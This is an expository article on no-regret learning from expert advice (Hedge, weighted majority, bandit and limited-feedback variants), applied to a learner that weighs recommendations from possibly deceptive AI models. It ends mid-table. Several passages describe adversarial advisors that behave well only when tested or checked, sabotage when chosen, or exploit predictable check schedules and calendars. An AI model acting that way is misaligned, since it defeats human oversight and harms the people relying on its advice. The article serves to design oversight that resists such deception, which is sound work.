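# No-regret learning from expert advice when the advisors are adversarial AI systems

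## Learners, advisors and regret

Prediction with expert advice is a standard problem in online learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with making decisions in sequence as data arrive. In each round, a learner receives recommendations from several advisors, acts on one, and then finds out how good each recommendation was. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have known simple rules that do almost as well over many rounds as the single best advisor. This guarantee holds regardless of the advisors' skill or honesty, which makes the rules attractive when the advisors are AI models, some of which may be deceptive.

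Microsoft's research assistant already has a feature, Council, that gives the same question to an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model (gauravanand, 2026, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*). A judge model then summarises where the two reports agree and differ, and the user picks one report or combines them. *Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025) describes a system that automates this last step by reweighting a committee of language models after each response, according to how well each has predicted.

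Nobody can yet reliably tell which models are honest, so a learner cannot simply listen to those and ignore the rest. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney and Africa (2026) tested four lie detectors on a set of models that included 13 whose written reasoning showed that they believed the opposite of what they said. They concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Testing the models beforehand is also of limited help, because some of them can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). This leaves the learner with the record of what each model advised and how that advice turned out.

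### One round

The learner is the decision process that receives the advice and acts. An advisor is a model that recommends an action in each round; the literature says "expert", however bad the advice. A loss is a number between 0 and 1 that scores how bad an action was. As a running example, take eight models that advise a learner on 10,000 decisions. Each decision is one round, and a round goes in this order:

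1. Each advisor recommends an action.
2. The environment fixes the loss of every recommendation but does not yet show it.
3. The learner draws one advisor at random, with probabilities set by its current weights, and takes the action that this advisor recommended.
4. The learner sees the losses.
5. The learner updates the weights, cutting an advisor's weight more the larger its loss.

The usual rule for steps 3 and 5 is Hedge. The learner follows each advisor with probability proportional to the advisor's weight, exp(−η × the advisor's total past loss). The learning rate η sets how sharply each loss reduces that weight.

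The learner cannot do without the random draw. As Slivkins (2019) points out in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, an opponent can predict every choice of a learner that never randomises. The opponent then gives a loss of 1 to whichever advisor the learner is about to follow and 0 to the rest. In the running example, the learner would lose all 10,000 rounds. That loss is spread over eight advisors, so at least one advisor has a total of 1,250 or less. If the learner draws at random, the opponent may know the probabilities, but it must set the losses before it knows the result.

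### Computing a regret

Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single advisor on the same rounds. Over T rounds:

regret = (learner's total loss) − min over advisors i of (total loss of advisor i)

Three advisors and five rounds are enough to compute one by hand.

| Round | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C | Advisor drawn | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | C | 0.9 |
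| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | B | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | B | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | A | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | A | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | | 2.4 |

A has the lowest total, so the regret is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2, or 0.24 per round. A is the comparator, the advisor or strategy against which one measures regret. A gave the best advice in only one of the five rounds, but its total is the lowest because its advice was never very bad.

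A learner that had picked the best advisor in every round would have lost 0.3 in total, and its regret would have been −0.9. No learner can guarantee a result close to this against arbitrary losses, because knowing which advisor was best in one round may not help predict which will be best in the next. The standard comparator is instead the single advisor that, in hindsight, would have been best to follow in every round.

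The learner picks an advisor at random in each round, so its total loss depends partly on luck. Theorems therefore usually bound the expected regret. A learner that gave A, B and C equal chances in every round of the table would have an expected loss of 5.2/3, or about 1.73, and an expected regret of about 0.53.

A learner is no-regret if its regret per round tends to zero as the number of rounds increases. Despite the name, its total regret may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) gives the strict form of the definition, in which the limit must hold against any adversary, even one that fully knows the learner's strategy. Hedge meets this standard because its expected regret grows at most in proportion to √(T log N) for T rounds and N advisors. With the same number of advisors, a hundred times as many rounds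 raises the bound on total regret only tenfold and cuts the bound per round to a tenth.

Suppose the best of the eight models has a total loss of 500 after 10,000 decisions, and the learner has 650. The regret is 150, or 0.015 per decision.

### What the learner sees and what it faces

After each round, a learner with full feedback sees the loss that each advisor's recommendation would have incurred, while a learner with bandit feedback sees only the loss of the action it took. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) gives the example of an investor who holds one stock at a time but has full feedback, because the investor can look up how every stock did at the end of the day. A team that deploys one of eight proposed software changes usually has bandit feedback, because the other seven never run. A bandit learner in the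 table above would have seen only the last column, which contains two of A's losses, two of B's and one of C's, so it could not have computed its own regret.

The literature uses "adversary" for whatever chooses the advice and the losses, even a natural process such as the weather. An oblivious adversary fixes everything in advance, while an adaptive adversary chooses after seeing the learner's earlier choices. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues observe that an investor with a small account faces an oblivious market, because such small trades have no measurable effect on prices. Slivkins gives the contrasting example of an algorithm that adjusts a website's layout. It may permanently change users' habits, and their later reactions then depend on what it did before. AI advisors could be either kind. A model can react to the learner's history if it can read the logs, but not if it starts afresh with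 each question.

Against an adaptive adversary, the meaning of "the best advisor" is no longer clear. Slivkins describes a learner that always follows advisor 1 and sees advisor 2 do consistently better, even though advisor 1 might have done better if the learner had always followed advisor 2. Ordinary regret doesn't account for this, because it uses the losses that actually occurred. Policy regret instead compares the learner's total loss with the total it would have had if it had followed the comparator advisor from the start.

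With full feedback, an adaptive adversary can cause no more ordinary regret than an oblivious one. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2014) relies on this known result and notes that the equivalence does not hold for policy regret.

### Weak, selfish and malicious advisors

The adversary in the theorem may control everything at once. A real committee of models is likely to be more mixed.

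An honest advisor can still predict poorly. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) models such an advisor as one that predicts correctly with a fixed probability μ in each round, independently of earlier rounds. Its errors follow no plan, so its record is a fair guide to its future accuracy.

A selfish advisor wants influence and doesn't care how well the learner does. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) had pollsters and weather forecasters in mind in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*. Some forecasters report a 5% chance of rain as 25% because the public dislikes being surprised by rain. A learner's weighting rule can also reward misreporting. Suppose an advisor believes an event has probability b but reports p, and the learner then multiplies the advisor's weight by 1 − η × (the distance between p and the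 outcome, which is 0 or 1). The part of the expected multiplier that depends on the report is η(2b − 1)p, which is linear in p, so the advisor can always maximize its expected weight by reporting 0 or 1.

An advisor that gives the event a probability of 0.49 will therefore report 0. If a second advisor is certain of the event and reports 1, the two reports average 0.5, although the two beliefs average about 0.75. If the learner instead scores advisors by the squared distance between report and outcome, an advisor does best by reporting its true belief.

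The usual regret bound still holds under this sort of misreporting, but only relative to what the advisors reported. Roughgarden and Schrijvers remark that such a guarantee is "not immediately meaningful", and I think the tie shows why, since the learner may match the best report while the committee's actual knowledge goes unused. They proved that no natural algorithm achieves vanishing regret measured against the advisors' true beliefs when the score is the plain distance.

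For other scores, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, found no-regret rules under which honesty is the best strategy for advisors that look only one round ahead. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, extended this to advisors that care about being selected in any future round. Their method's regret grows roughly with √(TN), compared with √(T log N) for Hedge, and they suspect that no truthful rule can do much better.

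In the model of Bayraktar and colleagues, a malicious advisor knows the true outcome of every round and how accurate the honest advisor is. In each round it chooses whether to lie or tell the truth so as to maximize the learner's total loss. Because it can choose to tell the truth, it can look like an excellent honest advisor for long stretches.

Hedge uses only the advisors' losses and does not sort the advisors into these kinds. The advisors can also change from round to round. Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, stresses that the guarantee holds for any set of advisors, including ones that adapt to the adversary during the game. A developer could replace one of the eight models halfway through the 10,000 decisions and the theorem would still apply, with the old and new versions counted as one advisor.

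### Guarantees for any sequence

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for this framework in Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*. Before any good predictor existed, he wanted to reason about what people could safely build with one, so he needed a precise definition of "predicts well". He proposed choosing a class of comparators, such as every strategy a living human could carry out, and requiring the predictor to do about as well as the best of them.

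This is commonly stated either as a batch guarantee, which covers new data drawn from the same distribution as the training data, or as an online guarantee, which covers any sequence of data. Christiano considered the batch version more or less impossible to use rigorously in realistic settings, because the data that a system encounters after training usually come from a different distribution. He thought the online version was almost as easy to achieve. I think deception strengthens his case, because if a model can recognise a test, its behaviour during the test is a sample from the wrong distribution, and no amount of similar testing will fix that.

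Christiano also noted that the size of the regret depends on whether the learner can judge candidates it did not use. If it can, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates (about 14 for a million). If it has to try each candidate to judge it, regret grows with the number itself. He acknowledged that these guarantees describe an algorithm's performance only crudely, and that a predictor could satisfy one and still fail on the few decisions that matter most.

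So the online guarantee drops the assumption that the future resembles the past, and it drops any assumption of honesty. It keeps several others, and AI advisors put pressure on all of them:

- Every loss lies between 0 and 1, which caps the harm that one decision can do.
- The learner observes the losses, and the numbers it observes are the true ones.
- The environment fixes the losses of a round before the learner draws its advisor.
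- The learner's past choices do not change later rounds. If they do, the bound on ordinary regret can still hold, but it no longer says how the learner would have fared with the comparator.
- Changing advisor costs nothing.
- At least one advisor is good.

The proof does not require any of the advisors to be good, but the result is of little use unless at least one is. If the best of the eight models has a total loss of 9,000 out of a possible 10,000, a learner that finishes with a loss of 9,100 has a regret of only 100, even though it made bad decisions almost throughout.

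## How weighting advisors by past losses produces the guarantee

The guarantee is simplest when one advisor never errs. Suppose each of the 10,000 decisions is a yes-or-no question, a wrong answer adds a loss of 1, and one of the eight models always answers correctly, although the learner does not know which. The learner follows the majority of the remaining advisors and permanently drops every advisor that gives a wrong answer. Whenever the learner errs, at least half of the remaining advisors have also erred, so the eight advisors shrink to at most four after one mistake, at most two after a second, and only the perfect advisor after a third. This rule, called the halving algorithm, makes at most log₂ N mistakes with N advisors, however many decisions there are and whatever the other advisors do.

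The learner can make all three mistakes, because the log₂ N bound is tight when the advisors split almost evenly each time and the minority is right (Brânzei and Peres, 2018, *Online Learning with an Almost Perfect Expert*). A learner that follows a randomly chosen advisor among those with a clean record does better, making at most 1.72 mistakes in expectation with eight advisors. The best possible rule follows the majority with probability 1 + log₄ x, where x is the majority's share of the remaining advisors. It tosses a fair coin at an even split and follows a three-quarters majority about 79% of the time. Its expected number of mistakes is at most log₄ N, which is 1.5 with eight advisors.

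### Penalties instead of expulsion

Halving eventually drops every advisor if even the best one sometimes errs. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) penalizes wrong advisors instead of dropping them. Every advisor starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer with more total weight behind it. The learner then multiplies the weight of each wrong advisor by a fixed number β between 0 and 1.

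The analysis tracks the total weight. When the learner errs, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer. That part shrinks by the factor β, so the total falls to at most (1 + β)/2 of what it was. After m mistakes the total is at most N × ((1 + β)/2)^m. An advisor that has made m* mistakes still has a weight of β^m*, and the total cannot be smaller than that one weight. Solving for m gives

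m ≤ (log₂ N + m* log₂(1/β)) / log₂(2/(1 + β))

Suppose the best of the eight models is wrong 500 times. With β = 1/2, the learner makes at most 1,211 mistakes, and with the gentler penalty β = 0.9, it makes at most 1,067. As β approaches 1, the factor multiplying m* falls toward 2 but never below it.

No deterministic rule can beat that factor of 2 in general. In the standard textbook, *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider one advisor that always answers yes and another that always answers no. An opponent can make a deterministic learner wrong every time, yet one of the two advisors is right at least half the time. When the weights are split almost evenly, a deterministic learner must still commit to one answer and may lose 1. A learner that picks an advisor at random, in proportion to the weights, loses about 1/2 in expectation on the same question. In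 the example, with β = 0.9, Littlestone and Warmuth's randomised version makes at most 548 mistakes in expectation, compared with a bound of 1,067 for the deterministic version.

A problem is called realizable if some advisor is perfect, and agnostic if no advisor has to be. Recent work still makes this distinction. For example, Ashkezari proves a limit on mistakes for realizable problems and a limit on regret for agnostic ones.

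### Hedge and its proof

In *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1997) extended the method from yes-or-no questions to any losses between 0 and 1 and named the result Hedge. They describe a gambler who divides his stake in each horse race among several friends according to how well each has been doing. When an advisor loses ℓ in a round, Hedge multiplies its weight by β^ℓ, which equals exp(−ηℓ) when β is written as exp(−η) and η is the learning rate.

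*Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) calls this rule's small regret "perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning". The proof is short. Let L* be the total loss of the best advisor after T rounds, L the learner's expected total loss, and W the sum of the advisors' weights. W starts at N because each of the N advisors starts with weight 1.

1. The final W is a sum of positive numbers, and one of them is the best advisor's weight, exp(−ηL*). So W ends at exp(−ηL*) or more.
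2. In each round, W changes by the factor Σ pᵢ exp(−ηℓᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that the learner follows advisor i and ℓᵢ is that advisor's loss. An inequality due to Hoeffding limits this factor to exp(−η × the learner's expected loss in the round + η²/8), for any losses between 0 and 1.
3. Multiplying the factors for all T rounds shows that W ends at N × exp(−ηL + η²T/8) or less.
4. The lower limit on W cannot exceed the upper limit. Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.
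5. The term (ln N)/η falls as η grows, while ηT/8 rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at η = √(8 ln N / T), and this choice gives

L − L* ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

The term (ln N)/η accounts for the extra loss from starting without information about which advisor is best. It grows as η shrinks because a learner with a small η takes longer to identify that advisor. The term ηT/8 accounts for the extra loss from reacting too strongly to individual losses. For eight advisors and 10,000 rounds, the best η is about 0.041 and the bound is about 102, or about 1 percentage point per decision.

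| η | (ln N)/η | ηT/8 | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 208 | 13 | 220 |
| 0.041 | 51 | 51 | 102 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 125 | 146 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 625 | 629 |

At η = 0.041, a loss of 1 cuts an advisor's weight by only 4%. An advisor has half a rival's weight when its total loss is 17 higher, and about a sixtieth when its total loss is 100 higher. A larger η would penalize deceptive advisors more heavily for their losses, but it would also make the learner easier to manipulate. In the limit of a very large η, the learner always follows the advisor with the lowest total loss so far. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give an example in which two advisors take turns being wrong, each just after it takes the lead. The learner loses in nearly every round, while each advisor loses in only half of them.

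The figure of 102 matches the textbook's theorem for Hedge. Other works, including Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019), give √(2T ln N), which is twice as large and comes to 204 here. Freund and Schapire's original bound comes to 206 if we know only that the best advisor's total loss is at most T. The algorithm is the same in each case except for the value of η. The larger bounds come from cruder estimates of how fast W must fall.

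### Where honesty might have entered

Step 2 does not require the advisors to be honest, even though the learner follows them with probabilities that depend on their records. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any eight losses between 0 and 1 and any eight probabilities, so the step is valid whether or not a good record predicts good advice.

Suppose the learner follows one model with probability 0.9, and that model gives advice that costs 1 while the others' advice costs 0. The learner's expected loss is 0.9, and the total weight W falls by 3.6%, which is 0.9 times the 4% cut in that model's weight. Every loss the learner suffers reduces W in this way, and W can never fall below the weight of the best advisor. If the best advisor's total loss is 500, the learner's expected total loss therefore cannot exceed about 602, however the other seven models mix good advice with sabotage.

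The bound depends on N only through its logarithm, so adding eight more models, all hostile, raises it only from 102 to 118.

The learner can also start with unequal weights, which Freund and Schapire treat as a prior over the advisors. The term ln N then becomes ln(1/w), where w is the comparison advisor's share of the starting weight. Suppose the learner gives half the starting weight to the model it trusts most and divides the rest equally among the other seven. With η still at 0.041, its regret is at most 68 against the trusted model and at most 116 against any of the others. If the trusted model turns out to be a liar, the bound against the others is only about 14 higher than it would have been with equal starting weights.

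Having several good advisors helps too. If four of the eight models each have a total loss of at most 500, the learner's regret relative to 500 is again at most 68, because those four models start with half the weight.

### Why the draw must be random and secret

The bound of 102 concerns the learner's expected loss, and an unlucky run of draws can cost more. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the actual regret is at most

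√(T ln N / 2) + √((T/2) ln(1/δ))

For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and the extra term is about 152, so the total is about 254, or 2.5 percentage points per decision. The extra term, which covers chance in the random draws, makes up most of the total and does not depend on the number of advisors. The result holds even if the opponent reacts to earlier draws.

The guarantee does not hold if the opponent reacts to the learner's current random draw. The learner can publish its weights and code, since the adversary in Freund and Schapire's model may know the probabilities, but it must keep the result of the draw secret. Otherwise it is as exposed as a learner that never randomises. Littlestone and Warmuth express this as an independence condition, which requires the learner's choice to have the probabilities set by the weights even given the current question and its correct answer.

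If the sequence of questions and answers does not depend on the learner's choices, Littlestone and Warmuth note that a single random number, reused in every round, is enough for the bound on expected mistakes. Reusing the number would be a serious error against models that read the learner's logs, because each choice would reveal more about the number and later choices would become predictable. Drawing a new number in each round avoids this.

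Collecting all eight recommendations before the draw is sensible but may not be enough. If the chosen model also carries out its own recommendation, it finds out that it was chosen while it can still affect the loss. A model that recommends a sound software change but implements it badly only when chosen violates the condition, and its recorded losses will not reflect the quality of its advice.

The learner does not need a random draw if its action is a number, such as a forecast, and the loss is a convex function of that number. It can instead act on the weighted average of the recommendations. By convexity, the loss of this average is at most the weighted average of the recommendations' losses, so the same bound of 102 holds with certainty and there is no draw to hide. A learner choosing among eight different software changes cannot average them, so it has to randomise.

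### Coin flips and the limit on any learner

No rule can do much better than Hedge in the worst case, and advisors that guess at random, without any deception, are enough to prove it. Suppose that all eight advisors answer every yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, and that the right answer is also a coin toss. Any learner then makes 5,000 mistakes on average in 10,000 rounds, and so does each advisor. But regret is measured against the advisor that did best in hindsight. An advisor's total has a standard deviation of 50, and the luckiest of eight is on average about 1.42 standard deviations better than the mean, at around 4,929 mistakes. The expected regret is therefore about 71 for any learner.

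The figure of 71 is below Hedge's bound of 102, but the ratio between the two tends to 1 as the numbers of rounds and advisors grow. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi credit this result to *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1995). So without further assumptions, nobody can improve on √(T ln N / 2) for all T and N, even by a constant factor.

The learner in this example did nothing wrong and could not have exploited the advisor's luck, so a regret of 71 after 10,000 decisions is no evidence that any of the eight models is deceptive.

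### A smaller bound when one advisor is good

Advisors that toss coins lose half the time, and one would hope that the best of eight AI models does better. If the learner knows in advance that the best advisor's total loss will be at most some number B, Freund and Schapire show that it can choose η so that

L − L* ≤ √(2B ln N) + ln N

With B = 500, the bound is about 48, compared with 102 for the general bound, and with B = 100 it is about 22. With a perfect advisor (B = 0), it is ln 8, or about 2.1, which is close to the halving algorithm's 3 and holds for losses of any size between 0 and 1. This bound is lower than the general one when B is below about 2,400.

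The allowance for bad luck also shrinks, because a learner's losses vary less when they are seldom large. When the best advisor's total loss is 500, the textbook's refined inequality bounds the regret at about 123 with 99% confidence, compared with 254 from the general bound.

The learner might be wrong about B, particularly if its estimate comes from tests in which the models behaved better than they do in use. For B = 500 the recommended rate is about 0.087, roughly double the usual one. If every model turns out to be much worse than expected, the formula (ln N)/η + ηT/8 still applies and gives a bound of 133. Being too optimistic about the advisors therefore raises the bound by at most 31 over the standard setting, which seems reasonable for the chance to halve it.

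When the best advisor makes only a few mistakes, some rules are slightly better than Hedge. If the best of eight advisors errs exactly once, Brânzei and Peres's bound is about 4.5 expected mistakes, while the formula above gives about 5.1. Their result also covers questions with more than two possible answers, and the worst case for the learner is a question with two.

### Learning rates for an unknown number of rounds

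The best η depends on T, and a learner often doesn't know how many decisions it will face. One remedy is the doubling trick, in which the learner divides time into periods of exponentially increasing length, sets η for the length of each period, and resets all weights when a new period starts. This multiplies the bound by about 3.4, to 348 in the running example. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) applies the same trick where the best rate depends on an unknown quantity other than T.

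The resets are wasteful because the learner discards every advisor's record just when it has become informative. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a better bound for a learning rate that shrinks smoothly, η = √(8 ln N / t) in round t. The rate is about 4.1 in the first round, 0.41 in round 100 and 0.041 in round 10,000. After 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 204, twice what a learner that knew T could guarantee. The regret per round tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

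When the learning rate η shrinks over time, the learner must apply each new rate to every advisor's total loss. Multiplying the old weight by exp(−ηℓ) after each round gives the same weights as recalculating them from total losses if η is constant, but different weights if it shrinks. If the learner only multiplies, a loss in round 1 counts a hundred times as much as the same loss in round 10,000, and an advisor that starts badly may never recover. Orabona notes that the standard analysis gives a vacuous bound for the multiplying version, and that recalculating from the totals avoids the problem.

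Keeping η fixed regardless of how long the process runs is worse, because the term ηT/8 then grows in proportion to T. Bayraktar and colleagues proved that a malicious advisor can exploit such a learner.

### What the learner's loss is compared with

The best single advisor is a weak comparator if all the advisors are bad, and it can also be weak when their behaviour changes. Suppose model A is perfect for 5,000 decisions and always wrong afterwards, while model B does the reverse and the other six are always wrong. The best single advisor then has a total loss of 5,000, and the theorem allows the learner to lose up to 5,102.

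The learner can compete with a stronger benchmark by treating whole strategies as advisors. There are 559,952 ways to follow one of eight models throughout or to switch once from one model to another. If the learner runs Hedge over all of these strategies, its regret against the best of them is at most 257. The strategy that follows A and then B loses nothing, so the learner would lose at most 257 in expectation instead of 5,102. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi note that efficient algorithms exist for this kind of comparison, so the learner doesn't have to store half a million weights. Littlestone and Warmuth had already proposed a simpler method, which stops cutting an advisor's weight once it is a small enough share of the total. An advisor that has done badly can then regain influence quickly if it improves.

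The theorem limits the total regret but not how it is distributed over the rounds. A regret of 102 could mean an extra loss of about 0.01 on each of 10,000 decisions. It could also mean the maximum loss on 102 decisions where the best advisor lost nothing, and the same loss as the best advisor on the other 9,898. The proof doesn't rule out that those 102 are the most important decisions, or that they include a mistake nobody can repair.

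The learner's total loss and the best advisor's total loss both come from the rounds that actually occurred. Freund and Schapire apply Hedge to repeated games such as rock, paper, scissors, with one advisor for each move. They show that the learner soon loses hardly more often than the best fixed move would have lost against the moves the opponent actually made. If "always rock" did well against those moves, that is partly because the opponent was responding to a learner that mixed its play, whereas an opponent facing rock in every round would have switched to paper.

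## What the learner must observe about losses

Hedge needs all eight losses after every decision to update its eight weights. A real learner may see only the loss of the action it took, see losses for only a few decisions, or see them weeks late. The losses may also come from a judge that makes mistakes or that a model has learned to please. Missing and late losses usually just raise the regret bound by a calculable amount. False losses are more dangerous because they can change which advisor the learner ends up following.

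### Seeing only the loss of the chosen action

Under bandit feedback, the learner has to estimate the losses it did not see. If it recorded a loss of 0 for every advisor it did not follow, the advisor it followed least would tend to have the lowest total loss. Importance weighting removes this bias. When the learner follows an advisor with probability p and sees a loss of ℓ, it records a loss of ℓ/p for that advisor and 0 for the rest. For example, if an advisor's loss is always 0.5 and the learner follows it with probability 0.1, its recorded loss is 5 in about one round in ten and 0 in the others, which averages to 0.5. The learner then runs Hedge on the recorded losses.

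Recorded losses can be far larger than 1, so step 2 of Hedge's proof needs a cruder inequality that covers large losses. This replaces the term ηT/8 with η/2 times the sum, over all rounds and advisors, of p × (recorded loss)². For one advisor in one round, p × (recorded loss)² is p × (ℓ/p)² with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is ℓ², which is at most 1. The expected regret is therefore at most (ln N)/η + ηTN/2. With the best η, this bound is √(2TN ln N), or about 577 in the running example, compared with 102 under full feedback.

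An advisor that the learner rarely follows is hard to judge. Suppose one model holds 93% of the weight and the other seven hold 1% each. The learner follows each of the seven about once in a hundred rounds, so it multiplies the loss it observes by 100 to account for the rounds it missed. A single loss of 1 is therefore recorded as 100, which halves the model's weight at the best η of about 0.0072, even if the model is usually excellent. If the observed loss is 0, the weight stays the same, even if the model's other 99 recommendations were harmful.

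Advisors often recommend the same action, and its loss then tells the learner about all of them. The algorithm Exp4 (exponential weights for exploration and exploitation with experts) makes use of this. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (2024) credits its regret bound to Auer and colleagues (2002). In each round, the learner:

1. adds up the probabilities of the advisors behind each action, which gives a probability q for that action;
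2. draws an action with these probabilities and sees its loss ℓ;
3. records ℓ/q for every advisor that recommended the action and 0 for the others, and then updates the weights as in Hedge.

The calculation above now runs over K actions instead of N advisors, so the bound becomes √(2TK ln N), as in *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice* (2023). For the eight models, the bound is 288 if they answer yes-or-no questions and 577 again if they propose eight different actions every time. A million advisors would raise the yes-or-no bound only to 743, so a crowd of fake advisors does far more damage when each can propose its own action. The bound also holds if the models read the learner's logs, because *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) allows the advice to depend on the learner's past random choices.

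An upper bound on regret of order √(TK log(N/K)) has been known since 2014, and *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (2025) proves that no learner can improve on that order in the worst case. The 2024 paper shows that a learner can do better when the advisors largely agree.

These bounds are all on expected regret, and the regret in a single run can exceed its expected value by more when the loss estimates are erratic. For a learner that sees only the loss of the advisor it followed, *Prediction, Learning, and Games* gives a bound that holds with 99% confidence, about 4,023 in the running example. The algorithm in *Explore no more* (2015) adds a small constant to the probability before dividing the loss by it. This makes the estimated losses slightly too low on average but keeps them from becoming enormous. The main term of its bound is twice that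 of Exp4, or about 1,154 with eight different actions, and a further term depends on the confidence level.

### Feedback that cannot identify the right answer

Importance weighting can fill in losses that the learner did not see, but only if some action would have revealed them. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give an example with three actions and three outcomes, which can be illustrated with faulty software. Each program is sound, has a flaw in part A or has a flaw in part B, and the learner must ship it, repair A or repair B. Afterwards the learner finds out only whether there was a flaw. If every flaw is in A, always repairing A loses nothing. But the learner sees exactly what it would have seen if every flaw had been in B, so in one of these two cases it must lose at least 5,000 of the 10,000 rounds in expectation. An advisor that can plant flaws no test reveals puts the learner in the same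 position.

Scoring advice against a single reference answer can cause a similar failure. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026), each question has several acceptable answers, as most requests to a language model do. If the learner sees one acceptable answer after each round but isn't told whether its own was acceptable, its regret can grow in proportion to T, even with only three hypotheses. If it is also told whether its own answer was acceptable, it can achieve regret of order √(T log T). For the same three hypotheses, seeing every acceptable answer keeps the regret below a constant. So a team that grades software changes by their similarity to one reference solution may never learn which model to trust, while recording whether the deployed change worked could be enough.

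### Checking only some decisions

Judging a decision properly may take a specialist's time, so a team may be able to check only 500 of its 10,000 decisions. This problem is called label-efficient prediction. The learner sees all eight losses in the rounds it checks and none in the others. In the textbook's rule, the learner checks each round with probability m/T, where m is the number of checks it can make. When it checks, it multiplies each loss by T/m (here 20) and updates the weights as in Hedge. Otherwise it leaves the weights unchanged.

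The textbook proves that this learner's expected regret is at most T√(2 ln N / m), which is 912 for 500 checks. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the checked rounds halves this bound. It gives (ln N)/η + ηT²/(8m), which equals T√(ln N / (2m)), or 456, at the best η.

| Checks | Textbook bound | Bound from Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,039 | 1,020 |
| 500 | 912 | 456 |
| 2,500 | 408 | 204 |
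| 10,000 | 204 | 102 |

Halving the bound takes four times as many checks. In the long run, though, few checks are enough. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that regret per round can tend to zero as long as the number of checks grows faster than log T × log log T. For a fixed number of decisions, the guarantee can be weak. With 500 checks and 99% confidence, their bound is about 8,900, not much below the learner's maximum possible loss of 10,000.

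The checks must be random. If the learner checks every twentieth decision, an advisor that knows the schedule can give perfect advice in those 500 rounds and harmful advice in the other 9,500. Its record will show no losses, and a learner that relies on it could lose nearly 9,500. With random checks, each harmful recommendation has a 5% chance of being checked, and each one checked is counted twenty times, so the record is accurate on average.

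The advisors may know which earlier rounds the learner checked, because the theorem allows later losses to depend on that, but they must not be able to predict whether it will check the current round. The simplest safeguard is to collect all the recommendations before drawing the random number that decides whether to check. Preparations for a check must also not reveal it in advance. For example, if the team books a reviewer the day before and a model can read the calendar, the model can predict the check even though it was chosen at random.

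A learner can skip most of its checks when one advisor is clearly better than the rest. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, by Castro, Hellström and van Erven, describes rules for deciding when to check the answers to yes-or-no questions. These rules use far fewer checks in easy cases, but still enough in the worst case to get the best possible regret.

A check helps the learner more before a decision than after it. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024), the learner can ask k times which action is best before it acts, as a platform might send a post to a human moderator. If the learner also sees all losses after every round, its regret is at most (T ln N)/k, or about 42 for 500 questions. If it sees losses only in the rounds where it asks, asking first lowers the order of growth of regret, compared with ordinary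 checks, only when k exceeds about T^(2/3), which is 464 here. Asking first can also prevent mistakes that cannot be repaired afterwards.

### Routing prompts on a feedback budget

*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026), by Wei, Pal and colleagues, applies this kind of budget to language models. A system receives T prompts and sends each to one of K models. People or a stronger model can judge the answers only m times. The paper measures regret against the best model for each prompt, which is a stricter benchmark than the best single advisor.

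This is possible under the assumption that a model's expected reward is a weighted sum of d numbers describing the prompt, with fixed weights for each model. The observed reward is this sum plus independent random noise. The learner must estimate each model's weights.

The first algorithm, LimFullFeed, sends each prompt to the model with the highest estimated reward. Every T/m rounds, it picks the unjudged past prompt that would most reduce its uncertainty and has every model's answer to that prompt judged. Its regret is of order dT/√m, ignoring logarithmic factors. The second algorithm, LimBanFeed, can have only the chosen model's answer judged. It favours models whose quality is still uncertain, and once it has used a model T/m times, it has one of that model's past answers judged. Its regret is √K times larger than LimFullFeed's.

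They tested both algorithms on RouterBench, with 11 models, and on Nectar, a collection of prompts with answers that GPT-4 had judged. The best of six models on Nectar won only 32% of the time, so choosing a model for each prompt could do better than always using the same one. The table compares the algorithms' total regret on Nectar after 60,000 rounds with that of a baseline that can evaluate only the current prompt.

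| Judgments | All six answers, looking back | All six answers, baseline | One answer, looking back | One answer, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 632 | 3,583 | 3,790 |
| 5,000 | 214 | 219 | 2,296 | 3,021 |
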